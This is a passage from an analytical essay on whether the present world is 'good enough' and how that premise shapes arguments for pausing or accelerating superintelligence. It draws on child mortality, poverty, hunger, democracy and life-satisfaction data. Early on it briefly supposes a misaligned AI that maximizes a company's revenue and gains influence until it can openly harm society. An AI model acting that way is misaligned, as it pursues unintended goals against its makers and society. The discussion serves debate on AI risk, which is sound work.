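# Whether the present world is good enough, and what that means for arguments about AI risk

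## What the premise says and which arguments about AI need it

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, executives and politicians disagree about whether that effort should speed up, slow down or stop. Most of the dispute is about how soon superintelligence might come, how it would behave and whether anyone could control it. But whether building it is worth the risk also depends on the baseline, which is the world as it would go on if nobody built superintelligence, or nobody built it yet.

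The status quo premise is the claim that the present world, continued on its current course, is acceptable. People seldom defend or attack it explicitly. Those who want a pause in AI development tend to assume that the years of the pause will be tolerable, while those who want to hurry tend to assume that they won't be. Sceptics about disaster also rely on the premise when they point out that the world has coped with everything so far.

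People in this debate worry most about a disaster caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of a system whose only objective is to maximize a company's revenue. It might earn the company money for some time, until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that openly harm society. The "x-risk" in her title is short for existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of what the future could have been. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if it killed no one. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, distinguishes existential risks from catastrophic ones, which might "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. He adds that a catastrophe could still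 lead to extinction through war, ecological collapse or the breakdown of infrastructure.

### Level, trend and trajectory

The status quo premise contains three claims, and each needs different evidence. The level claim is that welfare today is acceptable, which one would check by measuring how well people (and perhaps animals) are living now. The trend claim is that conditions are improving or at least holding steady, which one would check by comparing measurements over time. The trajectory claim is that the whole course the world is on is acceptable, with rare disasters weighted by their likelihood. Checking this claim requires estimates of events that may never have happened before, which past measurements don't provide.

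Child mortality shows how much level and trend can differ. Max Roser's *The world is awful. The world is much better* (Our World in Data, 2018, since updated) puts the share of children who die before the age of 15 at 4.4% in 2021, or 5.9 million deaths a year and 16,000 a day. Until the 19th century, around half of all children died, wherever they lived. The trend has been excellent and the level is still, in Roser's word, awful. He rightly sees no contradiction in this.

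Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Only the level claim is true of a rich country that waters its crops from an underground reservoir that is running dry. People live well there today, but harvests have begun to shrink and famine lies ahead. Only the trend claim is true of a poor country where disease and hunger decline a little every year while a hostile neighbour keeps nuclear weapons ready to fire. Life there is hard but getting easier, and a war will probably end it. Only the trajectory claim is true of a city in the second month of a plague, where conditions are terrible and getting worse, if the plague will end by winter and the city can expect centuries of good life afterwards.

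The easiest mistake in debates about AI is to assume that a past trend will continue. Nielsen describes how humanity has usually dealt with new technology: people innovate, problems appear, and institutions respond. He grants that this has worked well. Asbestos and leaded petrol were hard cases, but he says that for each of them there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He also argues that this record doesn't guarantee future success, because some future discovery could be cheap, easy to use and too destructive for anyone to respond in time.

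Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and it adds up for as long as one waits. Transition risk is the one-off chance that the arrival of superintelligence ends in catastrophe. If background risk were 0.1% a year, a figure chosen for illustration, it would come to about 4.9% over fifty years. A world exposed to this risk would have about a 95% chance of getting through those fifty years without a catastrophe, and its inhabitants could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had been safe.

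### Four standards for "good enough"

Even people who agree on all the facts about the world can disagree about whether it is acceptable, because they compare it with different things.

The lowest bar is whether the world is better than non-existence. This is the natural standard for anyone weighing extinction, since extinction would leave nothing in the world's place. Whether the world meets it depends on the neutral point, the level of welfare at which a life, or a moment of it, is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Grace applies the same standard to the future when she summarizes the common fear that misaligned AI would aim at outcomes "about as bad as an empty universe". Judging a whole population by this standard also requires a rule for adding good and bad lives together, and people disagree about the rule.

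Economic historians, and people who want to know whether institutions are working, more often ask whether the world is better than it used to be. The present does better on child mortality. But a society can improve for a very long time and still be a bad place to live, so the comparison supports the claim that the world has improved without settling whether it is good enough.

A health minister or a charity deciding where to spend money will care about a different gap, the one between the present world and what is achievable. Our World in Data measures this gap by comparing the world with the places that do best. In the European Union, 0.47% of children die before 15. If that rate held everywhere, yearly child deaths would fall from 5.9 million to about 0.6 million. Here "achievable" means "already achieved somewhere". If it meant "what a superintelligence might one day provide", almost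 any world would fall short, including the present one.

Last, one can ask whether the world is better than the available alternative. The answer depends on what else is possible, so a dreadful world can be good enough if every way out of it is worse, and a pleasant one can fail. This standard suits someone who has to choose, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that both courses open to humanity are dangerous, each in its own way, so neither is a safe baseline.

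An invented case shows how far the verdicts differ. An island has a million inhabitants. On a scale of welfare where 0 is the neutral point and 10 is the best life anyone has known, 900,000 of them live at +3. The other 100,000 have a painful disease and live at −7, so the average is +2. A century ago it was +1. On the mainland, where doctors can cure the disease and much else, people live at +8. Nobody can bring the medicine to the island. The islanders could all sail to the mainland together, but they might all drown on the way.

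| Standard | Comparison | Is the island good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than non-existence | +2 against 0 | Yes on average; no for the 100,000 who are ill |
| Better than the past | +2 against +1 | Yes |
| Close to what is achievable | +2 against +8 | No |
| Better than the available alternative | +2 against a chance of +8 and a chance of drowning | It depends on the sea |

If drowning counts as 0, the voyage is worth 8 multiplied by the chance of arriving. On average, it is better than staying if the chance of drowning is below 75%. The same island is therefore good enough if the chance of drowning is 90%, but not if it is 50%.

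The average also hides a conflict between the healthy and the sick. For healthy islanders, who score +3 if they stay, sailing is better only if the chance of drowning is below 62.5%. For the sick, sailing is better at any risk, since even drowning scores higher than the −7 they get by staying. At a risk of 70%, the voyage would raise the average but lower the expected score of nine islanders in ten. Similarly, Bostrom notes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have reason to want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure.

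If the island also has a volcano with a 1% chance each year of destroying it, welfare today and its trend stay the same. But an islander who would otherwise have fifty years left can now expect only about 39, so staying is worth roughly 1.6 instead of 2. Assuming the mainland has no volcano, the highest risk at which sailing is still the better choice rises from 75% to about 80%. An islander who looked only at level and trend would set that limit too low.

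### Whose interests count

Every argument about AI and the present is also affected by whose interests count. A person-affecting view, as the term is used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts those of everyone who might live in the future, whoever they turn out to be.

The two views differ greatly on how bad delay is. If superintelligence is delayed by fifty years, most adults alive today will die before it arrives. On the person-affecting view, that is an enormous loss if the technology could have saved them. On the impersonal view, if civilization could last a million years, fifty years is only 0.005% of the total, and a small reduction in the risk of losing everything would matter far more. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) presents the same tension as a motive, since reaching a wonderful future a bit later is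 fine for posterity, but members of the present generation might die just short of it.

### We have much to lose and can afford to wait

The case for delay, set out in steps, is roughly this:

1. The world would remain acceptable during a delay in building superintelligence. *(Needs evidence about the world.)*
2. Building superintelligence soon would carry a serious chance of destroying that world.
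3. Researchers and governments could use the delay to lower that chance.
4. The benefits of superintelligence would still be available afterwards.
5. Conclusion: humanity should wait.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine a taxi ride with two close family members. A bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump saves so little time. For a passenger with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death means an expected loss of 0.4 years, or about 146 days, which is some 42,000 times the five minutes saved. If avoiding the jump took a year of each passenger's life, accepting it would no longer look insane.

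Whether the wait for superintelligence is more like the five minutes or the year is an empirical question. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Nobody knows how many of these deaths superintelligence would prevent or how quickly, and only those it would prevent count against waiting. Background risk also counts against waiting. Someone who assumes that the world is fine in the meantime treats waiting as harmless, and then even a tiny reduction in transition risk would justify a delay of any length.

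Supporters of delay need not go that far. Grace thinks that even large efforts might achieve a delay of only a couple of years, though she allows that regulation and public distaste often slow technologies by more than that. She argues that a couple of years could be well worth having, because safety research continues, geopolitics shifts, and public opinion can turn quickly. She also suspects that narrower AI systems could advance medicine in the meantime, so the present generation might give up less than it seems. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a response that appears in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, denies that people worried about existential risk want nobody ever to build such AI. He accepts that humanity could wait too long, but considers that danger "far smaller" than the danger of not waiting long enough.

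An argument for a delay of this length needs only a weak version of the status quo premise. The harm from waiting a few years only has to be smaller than the risk that waiting removes, and even someone with a bleak view of the present could believe that. Defenders of an indefinite ban need a stronger premise, because the trajectory claim has to hold for as long as the ban lasts.

### The present is bad enough to justify the gamble

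People who want superintelligence soon can turn the first step around:

1. Without superintelligence, the people now alive face a bad prospect: illness, ageing and death, with background risk on top. *(Needs evidence about the world.)*
2. Superintelligence, if it went well, would remove most of these evils.
3. It is likely enough to go well that the expected gain exceeds the expected loss.
4. Waiting for better odds would cost more than it would save.
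5. Conclusion: humanity should build superintelligence soon.

Bostrom gives the most developed version, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He bases his calculations on the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He says the calculations do not, on their own, support any particular policy.

A world can fall far short of what is achievable and still be a great deal to lose, so pointing out how much better the world could be does not establish the first step. The 4.4% of children who die before 15 are a reason to call the world awful, but the other 95.6% survive, and their lives are no less worth keeping because Europe's death rate is lower than the world's. The argument requires a comparison between the baseline and the gamble, which depends on the steps about AI as much as on the step about the world. A bad present only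 lowers the odds of alignment one should insist on before taking the gamble, and anyone making the argument has to work out by how much, since the state of the world is no evidence that a superintelligence would be aligned.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis counts the length and quality of people's lives but leaves out most of what they want. He guesses that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also complains that the model excludes his own concern for future generations. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Answering critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that people have preferences beyond the length and quality of their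 own lives, and defended the person-affecting view as one possible component of a more complex ethics.

Häggström's figure is a guess, and stated preferences about a thousand-year life may not be very stable, but his objection to the first step is fair. If most people are attached to the world they have in ways that a count of healthy years leaves out, the baseline is better than the count suggests. The sick and the old may well see it differently, as they did on the island.

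### Powerful organizations have not ruined the world

A sceptic about AI risk can use the premise in another way, as evidence. The usual case for expecting disaster, in Grace's summary, is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be very bad by human lights, and that such systems would be able to take control of the future. Grace points out that one can tell nearly the same story about corporations:

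1. If powerful systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare always ruined the world, corporations would have ruined it.
2. Corporations have not ruined the world, and people keep the harm they do under control. *(Needs evidence about the world.)*
3. So powerful systems with such goals do not always ruin the world.
4. Conclusion: misaligned AI need not ruin it either, unless AI differs from corporations in some way that matters.

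AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the same point as a counterargument, saying that anyone who fears AI must explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

If "not ruined" means only that humanity has survived its corporations so far, nobody doubts the second step, but the conclusion then offers little comfort, since it is compatible with an AI that leaves people alive and miserable. For the conclusion to reassure anyone, "not ruined" has to mean that the world is acceptable on its whole trajectory, which is the status quo premise again. A sceptic who assumes that premise has not weighed the relevant harms and risks, including harm to animals and any background risk that companies and states are adding to with little visible effect so far. Grace herself hedges here, saying that the problems stay within human power to keep under control, "for some definition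 of 'under control'".

### A catastrophe would destroy a good future

The last argument is about why an existential catastrophe would be so much worse than the deaths it caused:

1. Without a catastrophe, civilization would probably last a long time and contain a vast number of lives.
2. Those lives would on balance be good for the people, or other beings, who lived them. *(Needs evidence about the world.)*
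3. It is a great loss if good lives that could have existed never do.
4. Conclusion: an existential catastrophe would be terrible far beyond the harm to those alive at the time.

The third step expresses the impersonal view, which no measurement will settle, but the second is partly empirical, and much depends on it. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point has an expected value at least a hundred times that of a million human lives. This implies that the future is worth at least ten million billion lives. When the value is this large, whether it is positive or negative matters more than anything else. If future lives averaged as far below the neutral point as the claim requires them to be above it, the same tiny reduction in risk would do harm on the same scale.

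Nobody can observe those future lives, so the level and trend claims about the present serve as evidence about whether a long future would be worth having. This evidence is weak, because a civilization that lasts for millions of years may not resemble this one at all. Someone who calls the present a moral disaster, but also says that losing the future would be the worst thing that could happen, needs to explain what is going to improve.

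That problem does not arise on the person-affecting view. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be terrible because more than eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, regardless of how good their descendants' lives would have been.

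## Measuring how well human lives go

International bodies publish figures on human welfare every year, and these are relevant to two of the claims in the status quo premise, the level claim and the trend claim. Each figure covers only one part of how people live, and over the last ten years these parts have moved in different directions. How someone judges the present can therefore depend heavily on which figure they pick.

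### Deaths and the length of life

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day matches UN data. The UN Population Division combines death registers, censuses and household surveys, and uses demographic models where a country keeps no reliable registers. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024) uses the 2024 edition of the UN data, which is still current, and gives 62.39 million deaths in 2024, or 170,463 a day. That is about one person in 132 over the year. The figure is a projection because the UN released the edition in July 2024.

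The annual number of deaths is a poor guide to how well people live. It was lowest in 1962, at 46.06 million, when the world had less than half as many people as today and they died much younger. UN demographers expect 122.9 million deaths in 2100, about twice the present number, mostly because the population will be larger and older.

It is harder to say how many deaths are due to ageing, because official statistics assign deaths to diseases and injuries. A woman of 88 who dies of pneumonia counts as a pneumonia death, though the same infection would probably not have killed her at 30. Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who campaigns for treatments against ageing, estimated in *Life Span Extension Research and Public Debate* (2007) that about two-thirds of all deaths have causes that mainly kill the old, which would be about 114,000 deaths a day at the current total. His campaigning gives him a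 reason to prefer a high estimate, but the share cannot be very far off. UNICEF's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) puts deaths in 2024 at 4.9 million among children under five and 2.1 million among older children, adolescents and youth. Those 7 million are about 11% of all deaths, and hardly any are due to ageing, so ageing accounts for at most about 89%. How far below that the share falls depends on how one classifies deaths such as a heavy smoker's heart attack at 55.

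Life expectancy doesn't depend on a population's size or age structure. Demographers take the death rates at every age in a single year and calculate how long a newborn would live, on average, if those rates never changed. Children born this year will live longer than that, on average, if medicine keeps improving. *Demographics of World* (StatisticsTimes, 2026), also using UN projections, gives a life expectancy of 73.78 years for 2026, up from 46.39 in 1950. Regions still differ widely. INED, the French institute for demographic studies, gives 79.6 years for Europe and 64.4 for Africa. Even so, life expectancy in Africa is now 18 years higher than the world average was in 1950.

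The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the rise in life expectancy. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), deaths in 2021 were 17.9% above the expected number, and global gains in life expectancy have not fully recovered. KSL's *Global life expectancy back to pre-pandemic levels* has a more positive headline, based on other research. Both may be right, since life expectancy could be back at its 2019 level but still lower than if progress had continued. KSL's article also describes a sharp increase in the burden of anxiety and depression, and rising deaths among people aged 20 to 39 in high-income North America.

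### Children who die before five

In countries where many deaths go unregistered, statisticians rely on surveys that ask women about every child they have given birth to and whether that child is still alive. A UN group then fits a curve through the results for each country.

WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, or about 13,400 a day. Of these, 2.3 million were newborns. The number of deaths has more than halved since 2000. ISPCAN's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that both the number of deaths and the death rate have fallen by over 60% since 1990, so falling birth numbers do not explain the decline.

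Child mortality is still falling, but the pace of decline has dropped by more than 60% since 2015. For illustration, child mortality halves in 17 years if it falls by 4% a year, but takes 43 years if the decline slows by 60%, to 1.6% a year. UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026) lists 60 countries, home to 42% of the world's young children, that risk missing the UN target for 2030.

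WHO judges that proven, low-cost measures and decent health care could still prevent most of these deaths, so the main reason for the slowdown cannot yet be that the remaining deaths are hard to prevent.

### Extreme poverty

The World Bank counts a person as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, including the value of food their family grows and eats. The line is adjusted for local prices, so that it buys roughly the same in every country as $3.00 did in the United States in 2021. Poverty figures come from household surveys of income or consumption. Few poor countries run these surveys every year, so economists estimate poverty in the years since the last survey by assuming that the poor share in national growth.

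The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number of people in extreme poverty in 2026 at 811 million, or one person in ten. The number in 1990 was around 2.3 billion, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview. In *Extreme Poverty*, the economist Mahler (2026) estimates that 60% of humanity was extremely poor in 1950, though he warns that estimates for the early decades are very uncertain.

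The last five years did break the trend in poverty, and the rate has not changed since 2019. If it had kept falling at its 2000 to 2013 pace, 243 million fewer people would be poor today. Mahler shows that the decline stopped partly because China and most other countries that reduced poverty quickly have now nearly eliminated it, so they can't bring the world total down much further. Between 1980 and 2019, 85 to 95% of the world's poor lived in countries that had reduced poverty over the preceding decade. Now more than half live in countries where poverty has increased over the last ten years, including Nigeria, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Sudan.

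Population growth makes this worse, because the poorest countries grow by nearly 2.5% a year and the others by about 0.5%. Suppose 100 people in a world of 1,000 live in a poor country, half of them in extreme poverty, and nobody elsewhere is poor, so the global poverty rate is 5%. After 25 years at those growth rates, the poor country has 185 people and the rest of the world about 1,020. Even if the poor country has cut its own poverty rate from 50% to 45%, the global rate has risen to 6.9%. The world has become poorer by the usual measure, although the poverty rate has not risen in any country.

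Forecasts of extreme poverty disagree. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* page projects that about 9% of people will be extremely poor in 2030, slightly less than now. The World Bank expects both the rate and the number to be higher in 2030 than today if economies grow as they did in the 2010s. Mahler projects a rate of about 15% by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths, which would add more than 600 million people. Because that projection covers 24 years and assumes no change of course, it is more a warning than a prediction. But anyone who defends the trend claim by extrapolating from the years since 1990 would need to explain why Nigeria and Sudan will soon do better.

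### Where to draw the poverty line

In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, which reclassified 125 million people as extremely poor without any change in their lives. Its figure for 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, or from 9.0% to 10.5% of humanity. Kraus, in *Poverty's meteoric rise*, calls this an increase on paper.

Both the poverty line and the estimates of people's incomes had changed, as Our World in Data explains. The World Bank (2025) derives the line from what the poorest countries consider poverty, and new data had raised those national standards. Part of the increase is inflation, but Sherwood News notes that the line also rose in real terms. Better surveys had also found that households in many poor countries consume more than earlier surveys had recorded. The higher line increased the number of people counted as poor, the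 better surveys reduced it, and the net effect differed by region. The revision raised the 2022 rate in sub-Saharan Africa from 37.0% to 45.5% and lowered it in South Asia from 9.7% to 7.3%. The World Bank interprets the results to mean that more people have escaped extreme poverty in recent decades than it had thought, but that the world is still poorer than it had thought.

In January 2019 Bill Gates shared a chart by Max Roser that showed extreme poverty falling from 94% of humanity in 1820 to 10%. The anthropologist Jason Hickel replied in the Guardian with *Bill Gates says poverty is decreasing. He couldn't be more wrong* (2019). He argued that the figures for years before 1981 rest on too little evidence and overlook what people lost when colonizers and landowners took the commons that had fed them. He also considered the poverty line then in use, $1.90 a day, far too low for a healthy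 life. He wrote that with a line of $7.40 a day, the number of poor people had risen since 1981 to about 4.2 billion.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose books defend the idea of progress, answered that the share of people in poverty matters more than the number, and that the share had fallen whichever poverty line one used. Joe Hasell and Roser addressed the point about the commons in *How do we know the history of extreme poverty?* (2019), replying that historians' estimates do try to include food and goods that people produce for themselves.

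Hickel is right that the distant past is uncertain, and the figure for 1820 is weak evidence. For recent decades, the two sides mostly accept the same surveys. Whether to use the share of people in poverty or the number depends on the question. The share gives the chance that someone born at a random place in the world will be poor, while a charity working out how many people need help would use the number. The status quo premise concerns both, so neither side can claim that the other is miscounting.

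Hickel has the stronger argument on the level claim. A person living on $3.01 a day does not have an acceptable standard of living. The World Bank also publishes a line of $8.30 for middle-income countries. About 3.7 billion people, nearly half of humanity, live below it, and the Bank judges that a single shock could push most of them back into poverty.

### Hunger

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the UN (FAO) has tracked undernourishment since 1975. For each country, it estimates how much food is available, how unequally people share it and how much energy a population of that age and build needs. It uses these estimates, rather than measurements of individuals, to calculate what proportion of people regularly get too little. UN News (2026) reports that about 645 million people, or 7.8% of humanity, were undernourished in 2025, down from 8.1% in 2024 and 8.6% in 2022.

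The long-run trend is downward, but Carbon Brief's *UN report* describes a sharp increase in 2020 and 2021. The last three years have been a recovery from that increase, though the size of the recovery is less certain than the headlines suggest. At the UN briefing on the new estimates, officials gave a range of 608 to 696 million for 2025. That range is 88 million wide, while the improvement is nearly 14 million since 2024 and 43 million since 2022. The errors in successive years are probably similar, which makes the direction more reliable than the level, but a single year's change of 14 million is weak evidence on its own.

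FAO also surveys people about whether they have had to skip meals or eat worse food for lack of money. By this measure, 25.8% of the world's people were moderately or severely short of food in 2025, down from 28.7% in 2020, according to IISD (2026). In Africa the figure was 56.6%. UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) reports that nearly one person in three cannot afford a healthy diet. Hunger therefore affects one person in thirteen if it means too few calories, one in four if it means worry about the next meal, and one in three if it means a poor diet.

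### Political freedom

On this measure, the recent trend is plainly bad. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks several thousand experts to rate their countries on matters such as election fairness, court independence and press freedom. It uses a statistical model to correct for some experts rating more strictly than others, then scores each country and sorts it into one of four groups, from closed autocracy to liberal democracy.

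V-Dem's latest summary, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 6 billion people, 74% of humanity, live in the autocracies, and only 7% live in liberal democracies. The share in autocracies was 50% in 2005, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). V-Dem calculates that the level of democracy for the average person is back where it was in 1978. The decline has now reached rich countries, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States (V-Dem Institute, 2026).

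India's reclassification accounts for much of the drop in the number of people living in democracies. Our World in Data estimates that the number of people with democratic rights fell by 1.7 billion, from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. During that period India, with 1.4 billion people, moved from "electoral democracy" to "electoral autocracy". The reclassification may well be correct, but India is near the boundary between the two categories. It still holds elections that governments can lose, and a slightly different threshold would remove about four-fifths of the fall.

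Critics have also questioned the experts' judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) looked at measures that don't rely on judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline. They suggested that experts might have become gloomier because there was so much talk of backsliding. But their data end before the most recent changes, including those in the United States, so they can't refute V-Dem's latest figures. The safest reading is that political freedom stopped spreading in the 2000s and has since declined. The size of the decline depends on how one treats India and how far one trusts the experts.

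### What people say about their own lives

All the measures so far describe conditions that outsiders consider important. The Gallup World Poll, a survey that covers most countries, asks people to judge their own lives. Respondents imagine a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 is the worst, then say which step they stand on. Gallup typically interviews about 1,000 people per country each year. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the World Happiness Report chapter that ranks the countries, averages the answers over three years.

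For 2023 to 2025, Finland has the highest score, 7.76, and Afghanistan the lowest, 1.45. The unweighted mean of the 147 national scores is 5.65. A mean weighted by population would be somewhat lower, because India (4.54) and China (6.07), with about 1.4 billion people each, average about 5.3.

The long-run trend covers only about twenty years, because the poll began in 2005, but it is better than most people would guess. Compared with 2006 to 2010, life evaluations have risen significantly in 79 countries and fallen significantly in 41. Most of the 21 countries that gained at least one point are in Central and Eastern Europe, while most of the eight that lost more than a point are in or near zones of major conflict. The pandemic had little effect on the averages. In the rich West, however, life evaluations have fallen in 15 countries and risen in only 4, and the average among people under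 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand has dropped by 0.86 points. Writers in those countries may naturally assume that the whole world is getting more miserable.

Gallup also asks whether people felt worry, sadness or anger during much of the previous day, and whether they laughed, enjoyed themselves or did something interesting. Negative feelings have become more common in every region, even though people in most countries now rate their lives more highly than before. Positive feelings are still about twice as common as negative ones.

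Self-reports exclude everyone under 15, so the youngest and most vulnerable children are missing. They also exclude the dead, so a country does not score lower on the ladder for having lost many of its people. Political freedom seems to affect the answers less than one might expect. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not democracies, yet both score 6.82, the same as the United States. Either people can live well without the vote or they judge their lives by what they think is possible for them, and the ladder can't distinguish between these explanations.

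### Does economic growth make people happier?

If economic growth raises welfare, the growth of recent decades has made lives better and more would help. If it doesn't, much of the celebrated progress has improved welfare less than income figures suggest, though longer lives and fewer child deaths would still count as improvements.

In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin questioned whether economic growth makes people happier. In any given year, richer Americans were happier than poorer ones. But average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen between the 1940s and 1970, while incomes had grown a great deal. Easterlin argued that people compare themselves with those around them, so nobody feels richer when everyone's income rises.

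Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). Using surveys from far more countries, they found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and they found no income level at which this effect stopped. Satisfaction also tended to rise as countries' economies grew. Easterlin and colleagues replied in *The happiness-income paradox revisited* (2010) that this confused short-term and long-term effects. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers in a boom, so happiness and income move together over a few years. But they found that over ten years or more, happiness had not risen more in the fastest-growing countries than in the rest.

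Helliwell and colleagues estimate life evaluations from six factors, including the natural logarithm of income per person, which has a coefficient of 0.297. When income doubles and the other five factors stay the same, the expected score rises by 0.297 × ln 2, or about 0.21 points. Raising the average country from 5.65 to Finland's 7.76 through income alone would require multiplying its income more than a thousandfold. If the share of people who have someone to count on in times of trouble rises by ten percentage points, the expected score rises by 0.28 points, a larger gain than from doubling everyone's income.

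These numbers understate the effect of growth if growth also funds hospitals and lengthens lives, because the model holds health constant. They may also overstate it, since happier people may earn more. Most of the differences the model explains are between countries, and Easterlin never denied those. Helliwell and colleagues report similar results when they control for each country's fixed characteristics. This is some evidence against Easterlin, though changes over a few years can still produce such a result.

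Recent history partly supports both sides. China, Viet Nam and much of Eastern Europe have grown quickly and are among the places where ladder scores have risen most. Most rich Western countries have also grown since 2006, though more slowly, and have become less happy. Costa Rica ranks fourth in the world, with an income far below that of the countries ranked near it. Each doubling of income probably raises life satisfaction modestly where people are poor, but among the rich other things can easily outweigh the effect of growth.

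### Averages and the worst off

Average living standards can rise without any improvement for the poorest people. Martin Ravallion (2016), in *Are the world's poorest being left behind?*, estimated the consumption floor, the level below which hardly anyone falls. Over three decades, the number of people living near the floor had shrunk greatly, but the floor itself had barely risen.

How much this matters depends on whether one holds the prioritarian view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. One way to apply that view is to take the square root of each person's score before averaging, so that a step up from 1 counts for more than a step up from 7. An average Finn at 7.76 and an average Afghan at 1.45 have a mean of 4.6, but with square roots the pair is only as good as two people at 4.0. Giving still more priority to the worse off would lower that figure further,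 until in the limit only the Afghan's score counted.

The World Bank uses a similar measure for income, called the Prosperity Gap. It is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to grow to reach $28 a day, which the Bank treats as a decent standard. Someone on $14 needs a factor of 2 and someone on $2.80 needs a factor of 10, so the poorest dominate the average. The gap halved between 1990 and 2013 but has since narrowed by barely 1% a year. Both the long-run improvement and the recent slowdown therefore appear in a measure that gives the poorest the most weight.

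National averages also hide differences within countries. Afghan women rate their lives at 1.26 on average, lower than the national figure. The world could be acceptable on average and still include such lives, so a defender of the status quo premise has to say whether "acceptable" means that gains elsewhere make up for them.

### Where a life stops being good

Whether an average of 5.65 out of 10 means that lives are good depends on the neutral point, the score at which a life is neither good nor bad. The bottom step of the ladder is the worst possible life, which is surely a bad one, so the neutral point must be above 0, but answers to the ladder question don't show how far above.

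This calculation uses two possible neutral points on the ladder, first 2 and then 5. Subtracting the neutral point from a score gives the surplus, which is how much better than neutral a life is. This assumes that each step on the ladder is worth the same and that people in different countries use the steps in the same way. Both assumptions are doubtful, but any calculation with these averages needs something like them.

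| | Ladder score | Surplus if neutral is 2 | Surplus if neutral is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 7.76 | +5.76 | +2.76 |
| Mean of 147 countries | 5.65 | +3.65 | +0.65 |
| India | 4.54 | +2.54 | −0.46 |
| Afghanistan | 1.45 | −0.55 | −3.55 |
| Countries with an average below neutral | | 1 | 46 |

The average life comes out 5.6 times as good if the neutral point is set at 2 rather than 5. Only Afghanistan has an average below 2, but 46 countries have averages below 5, including India, Pakistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh. If 5 is neutral, the average person in each of those countries has a life that is bad for them overall.

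The neutral point also changes which improvements are worth most, because a higher one makes death a smaller loss and poor quality of life a larger one. If neutral is 2, ten more years at 5.65 for someone who would otherwise live 74 years add 36.5 points of surplus, as much as raising that person's score by about half a step throughout the 74 years. If neutral is 5, they add only 6.5 points, as much as raising the score by less than a tenth of a step. Raising the average life to Finland's level would increase its surplus by a little over half with neutral at 2 and more than fourfold with neutral at 5.

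Few researchers have tried to find the level of life satisfaction at which living is no better than being dead, and their samples are small. Peasgood and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting preference weights for life satisfaction*, interviewed about 75 people in Britain. They used a method from health economics in which people choose between a longer life at low satisfaction and a shorter life at high satisfaction. If someone would give up every year at a certain level, that level is no better for them than being dead. The average level at which people would do this was about 2 out of 10. The research group IDinsight (2019) surveyed about 70 people in poor communities in Ghana and Kenya and put the point below 1.

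In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a pilot study for the Happier Lives Institute, Samuelsson and colleagues (2023) asked 128 people in Britain where on the scale a person is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, and at what point a person would be indifferent between living and dying. The average answer was 5.3 to the first question and 1.3 to the second. Because the same people answered both, the four-point difference comes from the meaning of "neutral", not from culture or income.

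Neither question fully measures whether a life is good for the person living it. People with bad lives may not want to die because they fear death, have children to care for or hope for better times. That would make 1.3 or 2 too low. People may also be dissatisfied with lives that are well worth having, perhaps because they expected more, which would make 5.3 too high. The studies also used life satisfaction scales, while Gallup asks about the best and worst possible life, so applying their results to the ladder is a guess.

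Gallup's questions about feelings provide a rough check on the neutral point. In every region of the world, positive feelings are more common than negative ones, so if a good life is one with more pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones, the average life in each region is good. This is evidence against a neutral point of 5, which would make the average life bad in dozens of countries. But Gallup asks only whether people had a feeling for much of the day, and an hour of agony could outweigh a day of mild enjoyment. The count also leaves out pain.

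A neutral point between 1 and 3 fits most of this evidence better than one at 5. This judgement is based on a few small studies, so it is worth checking whether conclusions that rely on it still hold if the neutral point is 5.

### Good enough by which standard

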